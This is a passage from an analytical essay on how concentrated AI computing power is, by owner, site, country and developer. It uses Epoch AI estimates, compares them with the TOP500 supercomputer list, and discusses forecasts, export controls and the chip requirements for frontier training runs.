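Epoch AI estimates the chip holdings of two smaller owners from their data centres. It puts xAI at about 550,000 H100e, based on the capacity of the two Colossus sites. CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud" (a company that mainly rents out AI chips), reported adding 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. It later published only megawatts, which Epoch AI converts into chips using estimates of the power each newer model needs. The resulting fleet would imply rental revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Including chips not yet installed, Epoch AI's total for CoreWeave is 852,000 H100e.

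According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the latest quarter in its published comparison.

Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two thirds, compared with 71 percent now. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found that Oracle's Nvidia chips were still included among those of unnamed owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e. Adding that million back to the current total of 20 million lowers the share from 71 percent to 68, so the correction probably explains most of the difference.

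Errors in the chip counts have a fairly small effect on the top-five share. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Across that range, Google's share rises from about 22 to 27 percent, but the five companies' combined share rises only from 70 to 72 percent, because extra TPUs add to the world total as well as to Google's holding.

### How many effective owners?

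Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world's total of 20 million. Meta had 2.3 million. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had 71 percent of the total, or 14.2 million, which leaves 6.9 million for the last three.

Microsoft and Oracle, like Meta, rely mainly on Nvidia, and most of the chips date from 2025. We can therefore estimate their totals by scaling Meta's 2.3 million by each company's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales relative to Meta's. This gives Microsoft 3.7 million and Oracle 1.3 million of the 6.9 million, which leaves 1.9 million for Amazon.

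| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | 3.7 | 19% | scaled from Meta |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 10% | remainder of the five |
| Oracle | 1.3 | 7% | scaled from Meta |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | Epoch AI |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | Epoch AI |

The figure for Amazon is probably a little low, since one campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100e of Trainium chips on top of the chips Amazon bought from Nvidia. Moving 500,000 H100e from Microsoft to Amazon would leave the Herfindahl index at about 0.13, which is equivalent to about eight owners of equal size.

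Depending on the guesses, the index ranges from 0.12 to 0.16, which means the effective number of owners is between six and eight and a half. The index is lowest if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have 2.3 million each. It is highest if Microsoft has as much as Google, Oracle has nothing, all Chinese buyers count as one owner, and the other unnamed owners are each as large as CoreWeave.

| | TOP500, November 2026 | AI chips, end of 2025 |
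|---|---|---|
| Largest owner | US Department of Energy, 25% | Google, 25% |
| Top five owners | 56% | 71% |
| Herfindahl index by owner | about 0.10 | about 0.13 |
| Effective number of owners | about 10 | about 8 |

AI chips are modestly more concentrated than the TOP500 by every measure except the largest owner's share. The difference comes from the owners ranked below the largest. Microsoft, the second-largest owner, has 19 percent of AI chips, while Shenzhen, second in the TOP500, has 11 percent, which comes from one machine.

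If anything, the comparison slightly overstates the TOP500 owners' shares relative to those of AI chip owners. The AI total includes every chip sold by five manufacturers, even those in the smallest installations, while the TOP500 total leaves out machines too slow to make the list. Epoch AI notes that its data also leave out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and including them would raise the hyperscalers' share. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns some jointly owned data centres to a single company. It describes its definition of ownership as informal, because it is based on who controls the chips rather than whose balance sheet they are on.

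The public sector has nearly disappeared from this ranking. Chinese owners hold roughly 8 percent of the world's AI chips, and the seven companies in the table hold most of the rest. All other governments, universities and companies share about 14 percent. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments promote to build up national computing power, but companies own most of these projects too.

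### A stock that more than doubles each year

The figure of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 is for chips sold, and a chip takes weeks or months to go into service. About 16 million H100e were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The computing power of AI chips sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total stock grows 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow from 12 million H100e in mid-2025 to about 31 million in mid-2026.

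Quarterly sales lead to the same number. Manufacturers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, sales would be 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over 6 million in the second, bringing the total to 31 million. The TOP500 of June 2026, at about 480,000 H100s, would then be about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips, half the share implied by the older figure of 15 million.

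At that pace, the third quarter added nearly 8 million more H100e. Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter. They were equivalent to 2 million H100e, twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. That is about a quarter of that quarter's estimated world sales and a tenth of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

These totals don't subtract chips that owners have retired, but Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because chips from the last two years make up most of the stock. Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) is a bigger limitation, because running AI agents depends on memory and links between chips as well as on arithmetic. By an index that includes them, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when H100e grew 2.6-fold. An H100e count can therefore understate the capacity of the owners with the newest chips,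 much as Linpack understates the capacity of AI chips.

### Few owners, many sites

The largest AI data centres are far larger than any system on the TOP500, but each holds only a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. By September 2026 its tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The table lists the ten largest sites in early June 2026, using Epoch AI's data.

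| Site | H100e | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 560,000 | xAI | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Pryor (North) | 310,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |
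| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | xAI | Anthropic |
| Nusajaya | 280,000 | not listed | not listed |
| Columbus | 220,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |

Together these ten sites had 4.4 million H100e, which is 14 percent of the estimated 31 million sold by the middle of the year, or about 18 percent of the chips in service if installation takes three months. By comparison, the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 have 50 percent of the list's total performance. The tracker may be missing some large sites, but ten sites would have to average about 1.25 million H100e each to hold half of the chips in service, and none of these was that big.

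AI computing power is less concentrated by machine than the TOP500, but more concentrated by owner. The Department of Energy's share of the TOP500 comes mostly from three machines, whereas Google had no site above 310,000 H100 equivalents, about a sixteenth of what it owned at the end of 2025. A company can spread its chips over dozens of sites and still rent them out or use them to run products such as search and advertising, because much of that work doesn't need one enormous cluster. Even the large sites aren't necessarily single clusters, because an operator can divide a data centre between users or many smaller jobs.

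The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Colossus 1 took the record in early September with about 100,000 H100 equivalents, then lost it to Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana in June 2025. The record went to Microsoft, back to Amazon, and on to Meta in February 2026. Meta and Amazon swapped it twice more by the end of May. By November, Epoch AI described Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site by computing power.

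The order is different when the sites are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle's Trainium chips evidently do less computing per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. The gap between the first two sites is well within the error of the estimates, which fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

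Power per site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than computing, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, compared with the 42 megawatts LineShine uses.

### What China may have

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100e. This total includes Huawei's Ascend chips, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia's as China's main source of AI computing power, and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls. It excludes chips that reached China in breach of those controls.

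Smuggling could raise China's share a lot. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding these to the legal chips gives China about 9 percent of the world's total at the median, and between 7 and 13 percent across the range. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled, and the country would still have only about half as much as Google.

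Other evidence suggests a similar share for China. Epoch AI also uses customs records and China's domestic production to estimate where chips end up, and finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The cluster dataset puts China's share at 10 percent measured in H100-equivalents and 15 percent measured in 16-bit arithmetic. The methods have different weaknesses, since smuggled chips can escape customs records and the cluster search misses machines that nobody publicises, but all the central figures for China fall between 9 and 15 percent.

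H100-equivalents (H100e) may also overstate China's computing power, because they are based on rated speeds, which Epoch AI cautions Huawei's chips may not reach in practice. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts it at 81,000 H100e, or 7 percent of Colossus 2, an estimate lowered from 89,000 in November 2026. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at 130,000 H100e.

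China's total could rise in other ways. The US government has licensed exports of Nvidia's more capable H200, though Nvidia had shipped none under those licences by January 2026. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which was legal in early 2026. Oracle's cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### Host country, owner and user

American companies own a larger share of the world's AI chips than the United States hosts. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned at least 78 percent at the end of 2025, while 72 to 75 percent of AI computing power is in the United States. Part of the difference arises because the estimates use different dates and methods, but American cloud companies also build data centres abroad. Chinese users have access to more computing power than Chinese companies own because they also rent some overseas.

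AI computing power is far more concentrated by host country than the TOP500. The United States hosts 72 percent, China 10 percent and other countries 18 percent, so the effective number of countries is between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how that 18 percent is divided. For the TOP500, the effective number was 3.2 in 2023 and has always been close to that. Counting the Chinese machines missing from the TOP500 would widen the gap.

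At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site or part of it, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The site's 510,000 H100e therefore count as Oracle's in a table of owners and as OpenAI's in a table of users. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 is building a site for OpenAI. Epoch AI expects it to reach 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million in 2028, and that capacity will count as Emirati by both location and ownership.

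The largest gap is between who owns AI computing power and who uses it. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025 and owned almost none of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rents nearly everything, mostly from Amazon and Google. Even a company that develops its own models may not use all the chips it owns. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Meta owns more computing power than OpenAI uses, but it uses much of it to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Since late 2025, Meta has also rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

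Anthropic has started buying its own chips. It ordered $21 billion worth of Google's seventh-generation TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, roughly what Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

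## Is AI compute concentrating faster than supercomputing did?

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrating about twice as fast as TOP500 performance did in the decade to 2013. The split between countries has hardly changed since 2019, because the United States already hosted most AI computing power.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare trends in concentration because the same growth adds a different number of points depending on the starting share. A group that doubles its holdings while everyone else's stay the same goes from 10 percent of the total to 18, from 40 to 57, or from 80 to 89. A fair comparison needs a measure that depends only on growth.

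### The odds of a share

Suppose a group holds *G* units of computing power and everyone else holds *R*. The group's share is *s* = *G*/(*G* + *R*), and the odds of that share, *s*/(1 − *s*), equal *G*/*R*. If the group's holdings grow by a factor *g* in a year and everyone else's by a factor *h*, the new odds are

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{g}{h}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The odds multiply by *g*/*h* every year, whatever the starting share.

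Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in the AI cluster dataset in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. The ratio of their computing power to everyone else's rose from 0.67 to 4, a factor of six in six years. That is about 35 percent a year, so *g*/*h* was about 1.35.

Measured growth rates give a higher *g*/*h*, 1.5. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public clusters 1.8-fold. Part of the difference from the first calculation comes from joint public-private projects, which are counted there as "everyone else" and grew from almost nothing. Without them, the ratio of company to public computing power rose from 40:60 to 80:15, a factor of 1.41 a year. The remaining difference is small enough that it could come from fitting a curve to all the years instead of using only the first and last.

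Comparing odds between the two years also cancels out the dataset's better coverage of public machines. If it covered them three times as well in both years, the true odds would be three times the measured odds each year, and *g*/*h* would still be 1.35. Only a change in this relative coverage over time would distort *g*/*h*.

| Group | Start | End | Years | Odds multiply each year by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
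| Companies, AI clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 40% | 80% | 6 | 1.35 |
| Five hyperscalers, AI chips, early 2024 to end of 2025 | 63% | 71% | 1.75 | 1.23 |
| United States, AI clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 70% | 75% | 6.2 | 1.04 |
| China, TOP500, November 2013 to November 2017 | 19.4% | 35.4% | 4 | 1.23 |
| China, TOP500, 2019 to 2023 | 31.9% | 5.9% | 4 | 0.60 |
| Ten fastest machines, TOP500, 2003 to 2013 | 20% | 45% | 10 | 1.13 |

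China's rise to 35.4 percent of the list, which Data Center Dynamics reported in November 2017, is the fastest national rise lasting two years or more for which the shares are known. Companies gained on the public sector faster and for longer. The five hyperscalers have gained on other owners of AI chips at the same rate as China gained on other countries, but the hyperscalers' figure is based on less than two years of data.

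China's fall was steeper than any of these rises. If the list's total computing power grew 41 percent a year, China's shrank by about 7 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 53 percent. But the list's coverage of China changed, because China stopped submitting its largest machines. With Tianhe-3 and OceanLight included, the ratio of China's computing power to everyone else's would have fallen by only about 2 percent a year.

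A single machine can change a share far more abruptly. LineShine multiplied China's odds by about seven in half a year. In June 2002 the list's total was 222 teraflop/s, according to KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002), so the Earth Simulator had 16 percent of it. These jumps are temporary. At the growth rates of the time, the Earth Simulator's share would have fallen to between 3 and 4 percent when it lost first place.

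The companies' rise is unusual because it has lasted, and it may be part of a longer trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a finding by Besiroglu and colleagues that academic institutions made about 65 percent of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and 10 percent in 2023. The odds that such a model came from outside academia therefore grew by an average of 1.29 times a year over those eleven years.

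### Concentration that feeds itself

Many people expect compute to keep concentrating because those who have it can use it to get more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a "reinforcing cycle" in which investment pays for larger clusters, and the clusters produce more capable AI, which attracts users and more investment. Anthropic's finances in 2026 fit this cycle well. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute was set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

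In the TOP500, large holdings have not led to faster growth, and the biggest holder has not pulled steadily further ahead. The American share of the list fell from 47 percent in 2013 to 30 percent in 2017, rose to 54 percent in 2023 and fell to about 40 percent in 2026. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories have the same share as in the list's first decade. Owning a fast machine didn't help anyone pay for the next one, because legislatures and ministries made those funding decisions separately.

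The cycle explains well why AI companies as a group have gained on the public sector. It's less clear that it favours whichever company is ahead. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic, the smaller of the two leading independent developers, has probably grown faster than OpenAI. Outside funding can also get a newcomer started. xAI, founded in 2023, had two of the world's largest AI sites within three years, then rented one of them to Anthropic. The compute went to the company with more customers, but the ownership of the chips didn't change.

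The cycle does not yet pay for itself either. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the leading AI developer would earn $14 billion in 2025 and spend $16 billion on computing. Media reports later put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing that year at $16 billion. Investors have covered the gap so far, and because the cycle depends on them, it can stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How long a lead lasts

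The opposite view is that concentration doesn't matter much, because machines soon become obsolete and leadership passes quickly. The history of the No. 1 position supports this. According to *Supercomputers in Japan*, six Japanese machines held it on a total of 17 lists, an average of less than a year and a half per machine.

The length of a lead follows from its size and from the growth rate. If a machine is *L* times as fast as its nearest rival and the speed of the leading machines grows by a factor *g* a year, the lead should last

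$$T = \frac{\ln L}{\ln g}$$

years. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the Earth Simulator's leap over its predecessor unparalleled in the list's history. The machine was 5.0 times as fast as the next one, and speeds were growing 1.91-fold a year, so the formula gives two and a half years. It held first place for two years and five months.

The record for a single AI data centre doubles every seven months, so the same fivefold lead would last only 16 months. No site has had a lead that large. In June 2026 Meta's Prometheus was 10 percent ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle site, enough to keep the record for about a month. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Papillion site held the record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100 equivalents, before Colossus 1 overtook it. The record changed hands at least seven times from June 2025 to November 2026.

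But those seven changes involved just four companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google, which owns more AI computing power than any of them, hasn't held the record since 2024. First place on the TOP500 was an equally poor guide to total computing power. In November 2002, five months after Japan's Earth Simulator took first place, Japan was still third in installed performance, behind Europe, according to TOP500 (2002).

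The lead in AI computing power has passed from public systems to companies and shows no sign of returning. From 2019 to 2023 the leading system in the AI cluster dataset was always a public one (Summit, then OceanLight, then Frontier), and since 2024 it has always belonged to a company. In March 2025 the fastest public system, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the computing power of Colossus. Leading public systems have grown 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate they would take 2.3 years to reach the level Colossus had then. Over the same period, the leading company systems would become about ten times as large if they grew 2.7-fold a year. Leadership does change quickly, but only among the handful of companies that can afford to compete for it.

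### Cheaper chips

A third claim is that falling prices spread computing power to buyers with smaller budgets. Eleven years after Roadrunner first passed a petaflop/s, every machine on the TOP500 had done so. AI chips deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so the same money buys about ten times as much after nine years.

Shares are another matter. The computing power that a buyer adds depends on its budget and on the price:

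$$\text{compute bought} = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{price per unit}}$$

If prices fall equally for everyone, *g*/*h* depends only on how fast budgets grow. The leading AI supercomputers have grown 2.5-fold a year, so a laboratory with a constant budget and chips that improve by 30 percent a year falls behind them by a factor of 1.9 a year. The hardware cost of the leading systems has risen at the same rate.

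Prices don't fall equally for all buyers, either. Dean estimates that Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024, thanks to its own TPUs, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI paid between $36,000 and $39,000. Google, the largest owner, therefore got about two thirds more computing per dollar. Smaller users mostly rent, and the hourly price of a rented GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, even though each new generation of chips is cheaper to use.

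Cheaper hardware can still spread computing power by bringing in buyers who couldn't afford any before. This probably happened on the TOP500 between 1997 and 2003, when the speed of the 500th machine grew faster than that of the 16th, but it has not happened there recently. Since 2014 the speed needed to enter the list has grown 1.28-fold a year, close to the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar. If performance per dollar grew at a similar rate for the processors in those machines, buyers at the bottom of the list are spending about as much as they did a decade ago. It has probably grown more slowly for 64-bit arithmetic, in which case those buyers are spending a little more.

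The claim holds for a fixed amount of computing but not for shares of the total. Keeping up with the largest AI clusters requires a budget that nearly doubles every year.

### Will a few developers use most of it?

The boldest forecasts concern how much AI compute companies use, whether or not they own the chips. Dean's forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about how AI might develop through 2027. He estimated how many chips manufacturers could make, then divided them among owners and among users. He expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expected the share used by the leading developer to rise from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. He used OpenAI as an example of the leader.

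That rise would multiply the leader's odds by 1.68 a year, faster than anything in the table above. Part of the wider shift in his forecast comes from companies moving their own chips to different work. Google's share of the world's computing power as an owner falls from 21 to 18 percent, but it goes from using about 30 percent of its fleet to develop advanced AI to using 90 percent, so its AI developers' share of the world total rises from 6 to 16 percent. The share of other American users falls from 23 to 11 percent, and that of users in the rest of the world falls from 18 to 11.

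In its first year, the forecast was close to Epoch AI's estimates. Dean expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company to use about 9 percent of the stock around then, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million, after a 17-fold increase in two years.

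Supply has since grown faster than Dean forecast. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will reach about 49 million H100e at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's 40 million, and about 120 million a year later. A larger total makes a 20 percent share harder to reach. OpenAI reportedly expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centres in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it has 12 gigawatts and computing per watt keeps improving by a third each year, it would have 19 to 20 million H100e. That is 16 percent of the total, within the 15 to 20 percent that Dean gave for the top two or three developers.

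In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI looked further ahead with what it called a naive illustration. It assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI has done, while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year and pass 80 percent within five years.

The odds formula gives a different answer if it is everyone else's computing power that triples each year. The odds start at 0.25 and multiply by 4/3 each year, so they reach 1.05 after five years, which is a share of 51 percent.

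| Years from start | Share if the world total triples | Growth left for everyone else | Share if everyone else triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75-fold | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.64-fold | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 2.45-fold | 37% |
| 4 | 63% | 2.10-fold | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 1.28-fold | 51% |

The two versions start from the same place and differ only in whether chip supply is fixed. If factories make the same number of chips whatever OpenAI and Anthropic order, each extra chip for them is one less for somebody else, and by the fifth year everyone else's computing power has almost stopped growing. If factories can expand to meet the extra orders, nobody else has to get fewer chips, but the world's total computing power would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year. After five years it would be 64 percent larger than in Epoch AI's version.

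The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold over the latest year in Epoch AI's data, slower than either version assumes. At that rate, two developers whose compute quadrupled every year would have 73 percent of the stock after three years and more than all of it after four, so the trends can't all continue. Epoch AI also concludes that the developers' growth will slow, they will come to dominate the industry, or both.

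A larger group of developers could much more easily hold over half of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used about 38 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their computing power each year, they would pass 50 percent in about a year if the world total tripled annually, or in under two years if everyone else's computing power tripled annually. Only OpenAI's fourfold growth is well documented, so the timing is less certain than these calculations suggest. Still, the five seem likely to hold a majority by 2028, while two of them would reach 80 percent only with both a chip shortage and a long run of exceptional growth.

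Several things could slow the concentration of AI compute. Meta and Google still need many of their chips for other products. Demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also be growing fast, and those models run on everyone else's hardware.

### Budgets and revenue

The record of the TOP500 is a limited guide to all this because supercomputers and AI clusters get their money in different ways. A public laboratory has a budget of *B* dollars a year. If it already has *K* units of computing power and each unit costs *p* dollars, its computing power grows in a year by a factor of

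$$1 + \frac{B}{pK}$$

which gets smaller as *K* gets larger. A company that rents out its chips earns *y* dollars a year on each unit and might spend a fraction *f* of that on more. Its growth factor is

$$1 + \frac{f\,y}{p}$$

and *K* has dropped out. The company can keep growing at the same rate however large it becomes, as long as customers keep paying as much for each unit.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows how large *y* can be. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the site's roughly 300,000 H100e and part of Colossus 2. Hardware for the original 200,000 chips cost about $7 billion, so 300,000 would cost about $10 billion at the same price. A year's rent could therefore pay for Colossus 1's chips, though some of the rent is for Colossus 2 and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

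Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, cost $600 million each and generate no revenue. Such large purchases happen irregularly. The Next Platform calculated that the new machines on the November 2025 list had a combined peak of 1.48 exaflop/s, about half of what the June list added and a little over a third of what the November 2024 list added. But sales of AI chips have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year.

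The formula for companies assumes that *y* stays constant, but it won't. Rents fall when there are more chips than customers want, and every owner's growth would fall too.

### Chips and electricity

Chip supply matters more for AI than it did for supercomputers, because the whole TOP500 would need only about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips. According to Dean, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had plenty of room for more AI processors, which in 2023 took at most 3 percent of its two most advanced production lines. Supply was more tightly limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the fast memory itself, most of it from SK Hynix in South Korea. Dean expected each to expand about 1.65-fold a year. With chips also becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, total growth would be 2.2-fold a year.

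After 2027, he expected the production lines themselves to become the limit and the 1.65 to drop to about 1.25, making total growth 1.7-fold a year. That is much closer to the fixed supply in Epoch AI's illustration than to a supply that grows with demand, so developers would be most likely to gain at the expense of each other and everyone else in the few years after 2027.

Shortages probably favour buyers who can commit billions of dollars in advance. Dean expected the share of the world's AI computing power held by smaller American owners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, to fall from 18 to 9 percent. Chip makers have some reason to resist this concentration, because a market with a few giant customers, several of which design their own chips, is dangerous for Nvidia. In March 2026, according to FutureSearch, Nvidia agreed to a partnership with Thinking Machines Lab, a young AI company,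 to deploy at least one gigawatt of its next generation of chips. OpenAI had about two gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Electricity limits the size of a single site more than the total compute a company can own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and identified power as the most likely constraint on growth. It predicted that companies would respond by training models across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly already done for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. With many medium-sized grid connections, a company that can do this can keep growing without owning the largest site.

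So far power has not held the largest sites back. The same paper projected that the leading site would reach 1 gigawatt in June 2027, but Amazon's New Carlisle site passed that in late 2026. If the American grid becomes the bottleneck, new sites will probably go to countries with spare power, such as those in the Gulf. That would spread AI compute across more countries, though its owners and users could stay the same.

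### The cost of capital

Hyperscalers paid for most of their early AI chips out of profits from search, advertising, software and cloud services. But according to Epoch AI, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth in spending depends on lenders and shareholders.

Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's computing power, quadrupling it each year would require spending to more than double annually, even after accounting for better chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

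Easy credit has spread ownership of AI chips by letting companies without large profits, such as xAI and CoreWeave, buy hundreds of thousands of them. If credit becomes expensive, these companies would probably have to stop buying before Google or Microsoft did, and might have to sell. Expensive credit would therefore slow the growth of AI compute and concentrate its ownership. Supercomputing had no equivalent, because a government that cut its budget skipped a machine, and its rivals could not buy the old one.

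### Export controls and national programmes

American export controls on advanced chips concentrate AI computing power by country. China's odds in the AI cluster dataset fell by about a third each year from the start of 2022 to March 2025. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, so the timing fits if China's peak in early 2022 was real. Dean expected China's share to hold at around 12 percent through 2027, helped by smuggling and its own chips. He also expected China's AI effort to become more concentrated internally as chips moved from ordinary business uses to a unified push for advanced AI.

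Controls also give China a reason to build with its own processors, and LineShine is the most visible result. Experts told Reuters that the machine may show more about Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency than about China's place in the AI race (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

Other governments have responded with their own AI programmes. One purchase could change a country's position on the TOP500, as the Earth Simulator and LineShine did, but there is now too much AI computing power for one purchase to have that effect. EuroHPC's entire budget for 2021 to 2027, about $7.5 billion, would buy roughly 210,000 H100e at the price xAI paid for Colossus, or 1 percent of the AI computing power manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

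Larger projects are planned, but even they would have a small share of the world's AI compute when they open. G42 and several American companies plan a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI very roughly converts to 20 million H100e in 2030. If the world's stock reaches 120 million H100e at the end of 2027 and then grows only 1.7-fold a year, it will be about 600 million at the end of 2030, and the campus would have about 3 percent of it. The host governments would also depend on American permission. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the United States could withhold chips from any national project that threatened its lead, and expects that lead to last at least six more years.

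Governments may have good reasons to build anyway. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. That bargaining power depends on chips that are located in Europe and owned by Europeans. A campus full of rented American hardware would increase the share of computing power located in Europe but give Europe little leverage in a dispute.

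## How many organisations can train frontier AI systems?

Four or five developers had enough AI chips at the end of 2025 for a training run of 10^27 operations, about twice the largest publicly estimated run. With another year to buy or rent chips, perhaps ten could have done a run that size. A fixed level of ability spreads to more companies over time. By May 2026, at least eight companies had a model that scored as high as xAI's Grok 4, which had been among the best in the world ten months earlier.

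As training runs grow, fewer organisations may be able to keep up with the largest, but the number that can reach any fixed level of compute only rises. The TOP500 supercomputer rankings followed the same pattern. A petaflop/s became common, but only eight owners were within a factor of ten of the leader in November 2026.

### How many chips one run needs

Suppose a training run takes *C* operations and the developer wants to finish in *T* seconds. If each chip can do *s* operations a second and spends a fraction *u* of its capacity on useful work, the run needs

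$$N = \frac{C}{T\,s\,u}$$

chips. For 10^27 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), on chips that do 10^15 operations a second at 35 percent use, *N* comes to 367,000, or roughly 370,000. Chips lose the rest of their capacity mostly to waiting for data or for each other.

That speed is for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is defined by the chip's 8-bit speed, 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit would need only 186,000 H100e for the same run. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, training has moved only partly to 8-bit, so the true requirement is probably between the 8-bit and 16-bit figures.

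Training for longer also reduces the number of chips needed, and developers seem to have done some of this already. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the computing power of the leading company machines has grown only 2.7-fold. Longer runs, fuller use of each machine and the use of several machines at once must account for the difference. If longer runs alone accounted for it, a 90-day run would grow to well over a year within three years, so this source of growth will soon run out.

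### How large the largest run is

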